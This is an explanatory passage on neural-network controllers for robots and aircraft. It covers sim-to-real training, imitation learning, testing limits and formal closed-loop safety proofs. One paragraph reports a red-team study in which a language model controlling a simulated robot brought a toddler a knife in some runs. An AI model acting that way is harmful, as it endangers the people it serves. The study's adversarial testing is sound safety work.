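Training raises the score in the simulator, even when the improvement comes from a modelling error. Suppose the reward penalizes deviation but not control effort. In a simulator without delay, the penalty is 1/(2(k − 1)), where k is the controller gain. The penalty keeps falling as k rises, so training pushes the gain up without limit. If commands reach the real plant 0.15 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 10. Raising the gain further still improves the simulated score, but the controller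 can't stabilize the real plant.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the masses, frictions, delays and sensor noise for each trial are drawn at random from ranges that should include the real values. If the delay in the example varies up to 0.2 seconds, some trials become unstable once k passes about 7.2, and training penalises these trials so heavily that the gain stays below that value. Robust control also designs for a family of plants, but it comes with a proof. Both approaches depend on the real plant being in the family.

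In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained networks in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, then ran them on the real arm without further training. For randomised training, they varied 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's links, the puck's friction and the time between commands. A network trained with fixed physics failed in all 10 real trials, while the same type of network trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12. If randomisation had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur by chance in only about one in 650 experiments.

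A network with memory, whose commands could depend on the puck's earlier motion, succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials (89%), close to its 91% in simulation. The task was more forgiving than controlling an unstable plant, though, because a puck on a table stays where it is when the arm stops.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning needs no reward, and its simplest form needs no simulator. Engineers record what an expert does in each state, then fit the network to minimise the average difference between its commands and the expert's. For robots, the expert is often a person. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes an operator steering the robot through a task hundreds of times before training begins.

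The expert can also be a program that is too slow to control the plant in real time, as model predictive control may be for a small drone. Engineers can run its optimiser in advance from many states, store the solutions and fit a network to them.

The resulting network takes the drone's twelve state variables as inputs, passes them through two layers of 128 units, and outputs four motor commands. It has about 18,400 weights, and computing a command takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or about 20 microseconds on a processor that does a billion multiplications per second. The grid method from the previous section would have needed 10²⁴ cells for the same drone. The network is so much smaller because it interpolates between its training states, but nobody has checked the commands it gives for the states in between.

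### From fusion plasma to car parts

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. A tall plasma drifts up or down ever faster unless the magnetic coils push it back, so it resembles the running example with a positive *a*. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single network in a simulator to command all the coils. On the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, the network read 92 measurements and set 19 coil voltages 10,000 times a second. It held plasmas in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

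The team varied uncertain plasma properties during training and penalised states where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to an instability that can end a plasma discharge.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races through gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Training its neural network took less than an hour on a workstation. The team then compared real flights with simulated ones, added the differences to the simulator and trained the network a little longer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second. Six of its ten losses involved a collision, four with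 the opponent and two with a gate. A human pilot can often carry on after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift's training had not covered recovery.

By 2026, learned controllers were working on factory floors, at least in trials. In November, Google DeepMind reported that humanoid robots succeeded 96% of the time on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal parts from jumbled bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars needed them (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*). One model followed the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Abel points out that a human worker makes almost no mistakes at this job, and that DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept.

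DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). If 24 of 25 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be between 80% and almost 100%.

Success rates also differ widely between tasks. The same model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model used for comparison scored zero on both. Gemini Robotics 2, from July, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

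General-purpose language models can now also control robots, and they are improving fast. They hold the top two places in the index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks that the company tracks, the share of tasks that the best system could do in at least four out of five attempts rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by November.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then ten scored ones in new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor line, but in only 31 of the 70 episodes on the other seven tasks.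 Across all models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller that handles the fast feedback. Delay is one likely reason, since *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) notes that language models are slow between commands. In the running example with k = 3, a delay of 0.44 seconds is enough to make the system unstable.

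### Good averages and bad states

A success rate is an average over the trials someone chose to run. Wang, Huang and Zhu say in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that neural controllers perform well, but that the lack of safety guarantees has significantly held back their use in safety-critical systems.

Training mostly rewards good average performance. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 times that for an ordinary trial, and one trial in a million ends in a crash. Crashes then add only 0.1% to the average penalty, which can easily be lost in the random variation between trials. But if each trial lasts a minute, the crash rate is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 60,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

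Feedback makes the problem worse, because the network's commands determine which states the plant reaches next. Suppose a network trained by imitation gives a wrong command with probability ε at each step, as long as the plant stays in states the expert visited. One wrong command can take the plant to a state that no demonstration covered, where the network may be wrong at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong commands can then reach about εT²/2 instead of εT. For example, if ε is one in 10,000 and T is 1,000 (ten seconds of flight at 100 commands per second), the expected number can rise from 0.1 to about 50.

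This is a worst case, and a stable loop often does much better. With a = 1 and k = 3, a constant error e in the command shifts the deviation by only e/2. A standard remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in a 2011 paper. The network controls the plant, the expert supplies the right command for every state the plant reaches, and engineers add these state-command pairs to the data and retrain the network. A slow optimiser works well as the expert because it can label any number of states.

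Small errors are more dangerous near the edge of what the network has learned. Suppose the expert is u = −3x and training produces

u = −6·tanh(x/2)

where tanh is a common building block of networks whose output always lies between −1 and 1. For deviations up to 1, the two commands differ by less than 8%. But the network's command can never exceed 6, so with a = 1 any deviation above 5.97 grows, while the expert would recover from all of them. The plant doesn't need to start out there, either. A steady disturbance of 2.7 pushes it past the boundary from rest, although the expert would hold the deviation at 1.35.

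Random tests would probably miss this. If starting deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, only about one in 14,500 lies beyond the boundary, and 1,000 tests have a 93% chance of finding no failure. A search that uses each result to choose the next test needs far fewer tests. If it starts with a deviation of 1 and doubles it each time, it finds a failure at 8. Repeatedly halving the gap between 4 and 8 then locates the boundary to within 0.02, after twelve runs in total.

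With dozens of state variables, there is no obvious direction in which to double. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for a simulated humanoid and racing car by using earlier, weaker versions of each controller, saved during training. These versions failed often enough to show which conditions were dangerous. The team trained a second network on that data to predict failure, then tested the finished controller on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. This found failures in minutes to hours, where random testing needed days. Random testing was sometimes inadequate even with as much computation as training had used.

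In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written versions, but when controlling the robot, one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models often misread their surroundings, a problem that the written versions could not reveal. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

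Engineers can put the failures they find back into training. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, keep a running list of the hardest starting states and draw part of every training batch from it. In lane following, for example, a car drifting quickly towards the edge gets priority over one that is only off-centre. The training objective then lies between the average and the worst case, but the list can contain only states already tried in training.

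## What a formal guarantee has to state

Engineers can retrain a network on every failure they find and still know little about the states they never tried. A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that covers those states too, as long as its listed assumptions hold. For a given controller, the general form is

for every x(0) ∈ X₀, every d ∈ D and every p ∈ P, the closed loop satisfies φ for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

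X₀ is a set of starting states, D a set of disturbances, P a family of plants and T the length of time covered. The specification φ defines precisely what the closed loop must and must not do.

The claim has to be about the closed loop. Verifying the network alone, which *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls open-loop verification, can be a useful step, but it doesn't show how the plant will move. For example, the tanh network in the previous section provably never commands more than 6, yet any deviation above 5.97 still grows.

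### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Suppose the actuator in the running example can't deliver more than 1 in either direction, and a may be as large as 1.5. An engineer picks the gain k = 1.6. Since k exceeds the largest possible a, the loop is stable for every plant in the family and recovers from any deviation below 0.667.

That claim leaves out disturbances. With a = 1.5 and a steady push of 0.1, a plant that starts on target deviates from it by 1 − exp(−0.1t). After about nine seconds the deviation passes 0.6, where even a full command is too weak to reverse the drift, and the deviation then grows without limit. A gain of 3 would have held the deviation at 0.067.

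The same loop shows why T matters. We can easily prove that a plant starting on target stays within 0.6 for the first five seconds. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) points out that many methods for neural controllers cover only a finite time like this. That may be enough for a landing, but cruise control has no fixed end time.

Some guarantees treat time as a series of steps. Akinwande and colleagues use a definition that requires the plant to be outside the unsafe region at each step. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres between steps 0.1 seconds apart, so a separate argument has to show that it also stays outside the unsafe region between steps.

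A guarantee for "every disturbance" must cover every way a disturbance can vary over time, not just every constant value. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) gives an example of a loop that is stable when every sampling interval is 15% too long or every one is 15% too short, but diverges when long and short intervals alternate.

Two simple rules show how this can happen. One replaces the state (x₁, x₂) with (2x₂, 0), and the other with (0, 2x₁). Applying either rule twice in a row gives (0, 0), but alternating them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8).

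The guarantee must also state the family of plants it covers, since Doyle's example became unstable when the actuator was 1% stronger than the model assumed. The order of the words matters here too, because a single controller has to work for the whole family. If a technician may have wired the actuator backwards, the plant may receive −u instead of u. The correctly wired plant needs k above a and the other needs k below −a, so no single gain stabilises both, even though each plant has a gain that stabilises it.

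### Stability, safety and progress

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to control. It classes stability as a liveness property and argues that control theorists have given safety much less attention.

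*Stability with a region of attraction R* means that small deviations stay small, and that

x(t) → 0 as t → ∞, for every x(0) ∈ R

With a = 1, commands limited to 1 and k = 3, R contains every deviation below 1. A persistent disturbance keeps the plant from settling exactly on target, so *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) defines stability for a set of states instead of a point. When the gain is 3, a is at most 1.5 and disturbances are at most 0.1, the plant settles to within 0.067 of the target.

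*Safety* means staying inside a set S of allowed states. To guarantee it, an engineer looks for an *invariant set* C inside S, which the closed loop never leaves:

x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0, for every x(0) ∈ C

C is often smaller than S. If the rules allow deviations up to 0.9 but the actuator can correct only those up to 0.6, a plant at 0.8 is still within the rules but may already be unrecoverable. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a set is invariant exactly when the motion at its boundary never points outwards.

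A stable loop can be unsafe because it may swing a long way before it settles. In Stein's simulation of a controller for the X-29, a small step command produced about 100% overshoot, meaning the aircraft's response reached roughly twice the commanded value. This stable loop would have broken a limit set at one and a half times the command. Stability implies that some region around the target is invariant, but that region need not contain all the starting states that matter to the operator, or lie inside the limits that matter to them.

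Safety doesn't imply progress either. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) illustrates this with a car that must reach a goal without passing it. Standing still is safe but never reaches the goal, and constant full acceleration reaches the goal but overshoots it. The guarantee has to state that a single strategy ensures both safety and progress.

*Reach-while-avoid* combines the two. With a goal region G and an unsafe region A, it requires

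x(t) ∈ G for some t ≤ T, and x(s) ∉ A for all s ≤ T

The parking task from earlier is an example once it has a deadline, such as one minute. Whether a system meets such a requirement can depend on the exact wording. Akinwande and colleagues require a single time t at which the plant is in the goal region whatever the disturbances have been. An aircraft that always flies through a waypoint could fail that version if it arrives earlier with a tailwind. Other tasks require repeated visits. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) considers robots that may leave an area where position measurements are good, as long as they return regularly.

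*Signal temporal logic* expresses deadlines. Its two main operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇, each with a time window. A requirement for the running example might be

□[0,60] ( |x| > 0.3 → ◇[0,2] |x| < 0.1 )

In words, whenever the deviation exceeds 0.3 during the first minute, it must fall below 0.1 within two seconds. With *a* up to 1.5, disturbances up to 0.1 and *k* = 3, the loop recovers from any deviation below 0.6, but it meets this deadline only if the starting deviation is at most 0.49.

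A formula in this logic also gives each run a score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula. *STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control* (2025) uses the score to measure how strongly a run satisfies or violates a requirement. If the deviation must stay below 0.6 and its largest value is 0.45, the score is 0.15.

### Assumptions that belong in the statement

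The *operating domain* is the set of conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold, such as speeds, altitudes, loads and weather. Leaving out a condition can be a serious mistake. Stein notes that a fighter's fuselage bends at a frequency that shifts substantially with fuel, payload and manoeuvres, so a guarantee for a half-loaded aircraft may not cover a fully loaded one.

Sensor error is harder to bound when the sensor is a camera. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images, and a short formula converts the estimates into a turn rate. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, then checked whether the worst errors within a given bound could push the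 aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline in 20 seconds.

The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors, but not with bounds that covered 99.7%. So about one estimate in 300 had an error outside the bounds that the proof allows for. The proof assumes errors that are as harmful as possible throughout, and a single bad image would probably do little, so this doesn't mean that one run in 300 leaves the runway. But it would still be wrong to call the aircraft safe "despite camera errors" without giving the bound.

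Actuators are limited in how fast they can move as well as how far. In Stein's X-29 simulation with a rate limit, the aircraft responded normally to small commands. Once the commands were large enough to drive the actuators to their maximum rate, a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. The guarantee therefore has to state bounds on the pilot's commands as well as on the wind.

The controller also has to act in time. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) lists several sources of delay, including computation, slow sampling and deliberate checks, such as those a chemical plant makes before changing a setting. The delay can also vary. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) reports that interference between tasks on the same computer can cause missed deadlines, and that researchers found significant timing jitter in CleanFlight, a standard firmware for drones.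 A guarantee should give a range for the sampling interval and for the delay, and hold for every sequence of intervals and delays within those ranges.

Most proofs use real numbers, but computers round. The effect is usually tiny. If the controller in the running example keeps eight binary digits after the point, truncating the command changes it by at most 0.004, which lowers the recoverable deviation from 0.6 to 0.597. But some proofs leave no margin for error. Teuber and colleagues describe a robot that can only drive towards a wall or stop. In exact arithmetic, it is safe if it never picks a speed that would reach the wall before its next decision. But once it stands at the wall, the smallest error in a command of zero causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because further small errors would still carry it forward, so the robot has to be able to reverse. The team found a similar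 weakness in a published cruise-control model that had been proved safe in exact arithmetic, and had to modify the model.

A proof about u = −kx also assumes that the computer is working, so the guarantee should state how many simultaneous faults it allows. That assumption may have failed on the A320 in 2025. Stein puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The usual defence is majority voting, which needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures. If three channels each fail independently at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the chance of losing two in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Five channels reduce the chance of losing the majority to about 10⁻¹¹. Voting does not protect against a design error, because the error gives the same wrong answer in every channel. Three copies of one neural network, for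 example, share all its errors.

### How each assumption shrinks the claim

With commands limited to 1, the running example is simple enough to work out exactly what any controller could achieve. At a deviation x, the plant and a disturbance of size d̄ together push outwards with strength up to a|x| + d̄, and the actuator can push back with strength 1. The deviation is therefore recoverable if

|x| < (1 − d̄)/a

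At exactly that value, the controller can hold the plant but can't bring it back. A delay τ shrinks the set further, because the deviation grows before the first command arrives. If the actuator is idle during the delay, the limit becomes (exp(−aτ) − d̄)/a. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Recoverable deviations |
|---|---|
| Commands up to 1, with a = 1 | up to 1 |
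| a may be as large as 1.5 | up to 0.667 |
| Disturbances up to 0.1 | up to 0.6 |
| Commands arrive 0.1 seconds late | up to 0.507 |
| Sensor may be wrong by 0.05 | readings up to 0.457 |

The last row is about sensor readings because they are all an operator sees. A reading of 0.48 could mean a true deviation of 0.53, which might be too large.

The plant and the actuator are the same in every row. If a is really 1 and the air is calm, the controller will recover from many deviations that the last row excludes. A company that wants to advertise a large operating domain therefore has a reason to choose optimistic bounds, and the resulting proof would be just as valid mathematically. Very cautious bounds can make the guarantee empty. If the disturbance could reach 1, recovery would not be certain from any deviation.

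### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The statements so far are *worst-case* guarantees, which hold for every disturbance within the bounds. Some disturbances have no natural bound. If gusts follow a bell curve, gusts of any strength will eventually occur, and one will push an unstable plant beyond what its limited actuator can correct. The strongest guarantee anyone can then prove is *probabilistic*, for example that the chance of leaving the safe set is below 10⁻⁹ in each hour.

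Samari and colleagues separate two uses of probability that are easy to confuse. In the example of the gusts, the plant's own behaviour is random. In a guarantee derived from sampled data, the samples are random, even if the plant is perfectly predictable. Such a guarantee has two numbers. The *violation level* ε is the share of cases in which the condition may fail, and the *confidence* 1 − β is the chance that the samples were good enough for this bound to be right. For a design that solves a convex optimisation problem with m variables, a sufficient number of independent samples is

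N = (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + m)

With ten variables, a violation level ε of 1% and β of one in ten billion, this gives about 6,600 samples. Lowering β adds relatively few samples, since even β = 1% would need about 2,900. Lowering ε adds many more, and an ε of one in a billion would take 66 billion samples. Samari and colleagues warn that rare but critical violations remain possible at any ε above zero. The violation level also refers to the distribution that the engineers sampled from, and bad cases may be far more common when the closed loop runs than they were in the samples.

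Random sampling can also be a poor substitute for worst-case analysis. Lin and colleagues tested a simulated rover with 10,000 random sequences of position errors from each starting state on a grid. The tests missed many unsafe states that their worst-case calculation found, and adding more samples barely changed the result.

### A checklist before deployment

A complete guarantee would specify:

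1. the exact controller, including its parameters, software version and number format
2. the family of plants, with a bound on each uncertain quantity and on whatever the model leaves out
3. the starting states and the operating domain, in terms that someone can check in service
4. the disturbances, including operator commands, and how fast they may vary
5. the largest sensor errors, and where those bounds came from
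6. the actuators' limits on size and rate, and their lag
7. the ranges of the sampling interval and the delay
8. the hardware faults that the system must survive
9. the specification as a formula, covering both safety and progress, with its time horizon
10. whether the claim is worst-case or probabilistic and, if probabilistic, what is random, over what period, and with what confidence

It would also come with a proof that other people can check. No proof of the formula in item 9 can establish whether that formula captures what people need.

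All ten items apply to any controller, and several are no harder for a learned one. The motor's maximum force and the wind are the same whether a network or a textbook formula commands the motor. Timing can even be easier, because a simple network does the same number of multiplications for every command, while an optimiser may need more steps in some states than in others.

The first item gets harder because retraining changes thousands of parameters at once, and the old proof no longer applies to the new network. Rounding happens in every network operation, and Teuber and colleagues note that verifying networks with rounded arithmetic is known to be computationally hard in general. Sensor error is the hardest item when a network interprets images, since nobody can derive the network's largest error from the physics of the camera. The taxiing bounds came from a set of test images, so a new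 kind of shadow on the runway could cause an error that exceeds them.

A learned controller may also support a weaker guarantee than the controller it imitates. Lin and colleagues studied a rover that drives in the dark, where its position error can grow by 0.1 metres every second until it turns on its headlights. They compared an optimising controller with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had a smaller provably safe region, partly because its imitation was imperfect and partly because the tool that bounded its commands was imprecise. To keep the guarantee under the network's control, the rover had to turn on its headlights slightly earlier.

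## The case for proving the closed loop before deployment

Some computer scientists and control theorists argue that nobody should deploy a controller that could kill someone until they have proved that the closed loop is safe. Platzer (2019), in *Programming Cyber-Physical Systems With Logic*, sums up this view as "CPSs deserve proofs as safety evidence!" (CPS stands for cyber-physical system). People trust their lives to such systems whenever they get into a car or an aeroplane, and tests only sample the runs that a proof would cover. Platzer points out that a computer-controlled system can behave radically differently in two situations, so a good result in one reveals little about the other.

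*André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2014 MIRI interview, lists early uses of KeYmaera, his group's theorem prover, in cars, mobile robots and surgical robotics. The group was also working with the US aviation regulator on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends the argument from control to AI in general. It proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a sound probability bound. In the previous section's guarantee, the world model supplies the family of plants and the disturbances, and the safety specification is φ.

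One argument for proving the closed loop before deployment is that testing alone can't assure safety, because it relies on the tested conditions matching those in service. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely before other drivers learn to cut in front of it. Another argument comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection must have helped too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

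Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to be hard to write for open-ended systems, since nobody can define precisely when a chatbot's advice is harmful. They call writing specifications routine in automated controller design, citing Paulo Tabuada, who worked with researchers such as Majid Zamani to develop the synthesis from finite maps described earlier. They reply to the objection that the world model may be wrong by arguing that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit.

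### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A proof about a closed loop has to cover infinitely many trajectories. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to do this in the 1890s without solving the equations for any of them. The engineer looks for a function V of the state, comparable to the height of a ball in a bowl, that satisfies

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, dV/dt < 0 for x ≠ 0

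The rate dV/dt follows from the plant's equations and the controller. If V falls along every trajectory, the state must approach the target, where V is lowest. With a persistent disturbance, V can fall only outside a small zone around the target, and the proof shows that the state settles into that zone.

Take the running example with a up to 1.5, disturbances d up to 0.1 in either direction, and the controller u = −2x, limited to size 1. Let V = x². Then

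dV/dt = 2x(ax + u + d)

For deviations up to 0.5, the command stays within its limit, and the worst case is

dV/dt ≤ −x² + 0.2|x| = −|x|(|x| − 0.2)

This is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.2. Above 0.5, the actuator delivers its full effort of 1 and no more, so

dV/dt ≤ 2|x|(1.5|x| − 0.9)

which is negative as long as |x| is below 0.6. V therefore falls everywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A plant that starts below 0.6 stays below it and settles to within 0.2, for every allowed value of a and every disturbance within the bound, however it varies over time. Neither number can be improved for this controller. A steady disturbance of 0.1 holds the plant at 0.2 when a = 1.5, and 0.6 is the recoverable limit from the previous section.

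With two or more state variables, V may fall throughout a square of states while the plant still leaves the square through one side. The engineer therefore looks for the largest c for which the set V < c lies inside the square. A trajectory can't leave that set, because V would have to rise.

A *barrier certificate* proves safety without proving that the plant settles. Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, require a function B with

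B(x) < 0 for every starting state
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

A trajectory can become unsafe only if B rises through zero, but B is falling wherever it equals zero. Suppose the running example starts within 0.4 of the target, and deviations of 0.6 or more are unsafe. Then B = x² − 0.25 works. It is negative at 0.4 and positive at 0.6, and at a deviation of 0.5, where it equals zero, its rate of change is at most −0.15. Showing that B is falling there takes only two checks, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, whereas the Lyapunov proof had to cover every deviation between 0.2 and 0.6.

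Some sets have no proof that the plant will stay inside them, because no controller can keep it there. Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of a plant with dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = x₂ that must stay inside the unit circle. At the point (0, 1), x₂ is growing and u affects only x₁, so the plant leaves the circle whatever u is.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis doesn't require anyone to guess a function. A program starts with a box containing all the starting states, bounds the commands the network can issue within it, and uses those bounds to compute a new box containing every state the plant can be in one step later. It repeats this for every step the guarantee has to cover and checks that no box touches the unsafe region.

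The program can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it makes them slightly too large. Such an *over-approximation* includes every state the plant can reach and may include some it can't. If the enlarged sets avoid the unsafe region, the real trajectories do too. If the enlarged sets touch it, the controller may be unsafe, or the sets may be too large.

The excess can build up quickly. Take the running example with a = 1.5, no disturbance and u = −2x, and approximate each step of 0.1 seconds by

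next x = x + 0.1(1.5x + u) = 1.15x + 0.1u

If the deviation starts between 0.2 and 0.3, the command lies between −0.6 and −0.4. A program that tracks only these two ranges computes a next deviation between 0.17 and 0.305, while the true range is 0.19 to 0.285. The computed range grows because it allows for a large deviation together with a weak command, a combination this controller never produces. After eight steps, the computed range reaches 0.72, beyond the recoverable limit of 0.6, even though the true deviation has fallen at every step.

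Keeping the formula u = −2x and combining terms before bounding them fixes the problem in this case. The next deviation is then 0.95x, so the range shrinks as it should.

Boxes also swell because of their shape. If a plant rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees at each step, every set returns to where it began after eight steps. But a program that draws a new upright box around the rotated one at each step widens it by a factor of √2 each time, so the final box is 16 times too wide. Better tools use slanted or curved shapes, or split the box into small pieces and follow each separately.

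Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, objects that over-approximation limits these guarantees in practice to a few seconds, which is little use for a flight of several hours. If the loop is stable enough, though, the boxes for one step may lie wholly inside those for the previous step. The program has then found an invariant set, and the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

Mitsch prefers to split the verification into two steps. A theorem prover first shows that the plant stays safe for unlimited time under any controller that keeps within a *control envelope*, a set of allowed commands for each state. In the running example, the envelope might require a command below −0.85 whenever the deviation is 0.5. This proof doesn't involve the network. A second tool then checks that the network always keeps within the envelope, which is much easier because it is an open-loop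 question.

### Bounding a neural network

All of these methods need bounds on what the network will do across a whole range of states. The controller in the running example happens to be a network with two neurons:

u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1)

Each "max" term is a *ReLU*, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The formula gives −2x for deviations between −0.5 and 0.5, −1 above that range, and 1 below it.

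To prove that the loop pushes every deviation x between 0.3 and 0.55 back towards the target, even with a = 1.5 and a disturbance of 0.1, we must show that the rate 1.5x + 0.1 + u is negative throughout that range.

*Bound propagation* carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. The left-hand neuron outputs between 1.6 and 2.1 and the right-hand one between 0 and 0.1, so u lies between −1.1 and −0.5. This gives an upper bound on the rate of 0.825 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.425. The true rate is never positive, but this bound is too loose to prove it.

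*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem at a neuron that might be either on or off, here the one on the right:

- If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and the network reduces to u = −2x. The rate is 0.1 − 0.5x, which is at most −0.05.
- If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and the network reduces to u = −1. The rate is 1.5x − 0.9, which is at most −0.075.

Both bounds are negative, so the claim is proved for every deviation in the range. In a larger network, the program drops each branch once its bound proves the claim there, and keeps splitting the rest. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ branches, so tight bounds matter a great deal. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each undecided neuron between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Those lines would have proved the claim in this example without branching, but in a deep network the gaps between the lines and the neurons' actual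 outputs add up from layer to layer.

### Training a controller together with its proof

An engineer who trains a network first and looks for a safety proof afterwards may not find one, because the training did not favour controllers that are easy to prove safe. The usual solution is a loop between a learner and a verifier.

Suppose training has produced u = −1.6x for the running example, and the barrier is still B = x² − 0.25. The verifier searches for a state on the barrier where the deviation can grow. It finds x = 0.5, where a = 1.5 and a disturbance of 0.1 give a rate of 0.75 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.05. The learner adds this counterexample to its training data and adjusts the controller until the rate is negative there, which requires a gain above 1.7. If the new gain is 2, the verifier finds no counterexample. Because its search covers every state on the barrier, this result proves that the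 deviation cannot grow at any of them.

In the version by Deshmukh and colleagues, the engineer supplies the barrier function and the loop trains only the controller. The training score is the worst result over all the states collected so far, so a new controller can't score well if it fails on an earlier counterexample. The verifier is the solver dReal. If it reports that no counterexample exists, that is correct, but if it returns a small box of states that might violate the conditions, the box may not contain a real counterexample.

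In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train the controller and the Lyapunov function together, as two neural networks. Starting both from random values often fails, so they first train the controller to copy a linear-quadratic regulator, then fit a Lyapunov function to it, and then adjust both at once. During training, they use a quick search to find states where the Lyapunov function rises, and add these to the training data. This search can miss some, so a slower, exhaustive solver does the final check.

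That solver divides the state space into cells. In each cell it looks for the largest possible value of V(next state) − V(current state), and it certifies the cell if even an upper bound on this value is negative. It describes each undecided neuron exactly by means of a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. For the right-hand neuron in the example above, with output z and an auxiliary variable s, the conditions are

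z − s = 2x − 1, 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.1b, 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.4(1 − b)

If b is 1, s is zero and the neuron outputs 2x − 1. If b is 0, the neuron outputs zero. Branching on the neuron now means branching on b, and optimisation programs have branched on binary variables for decades in problems such as scheduling.

With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the learner. A certificate can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a formal proof. The tools for learned controllers are not yet that small. Mitsch complains that closed-loop verifiers contain a lot of code that must be correct for the result to hold, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli depend on CPLEX, a large commercial optimiser.

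### Certificates found in 2026

A network that represents a Lyapunov function can break any of the conditions on V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid part of the problem by choosing networks whose structure makes V positive away from the target, so that only the decrease remains to be proved. Their most successful design has the form

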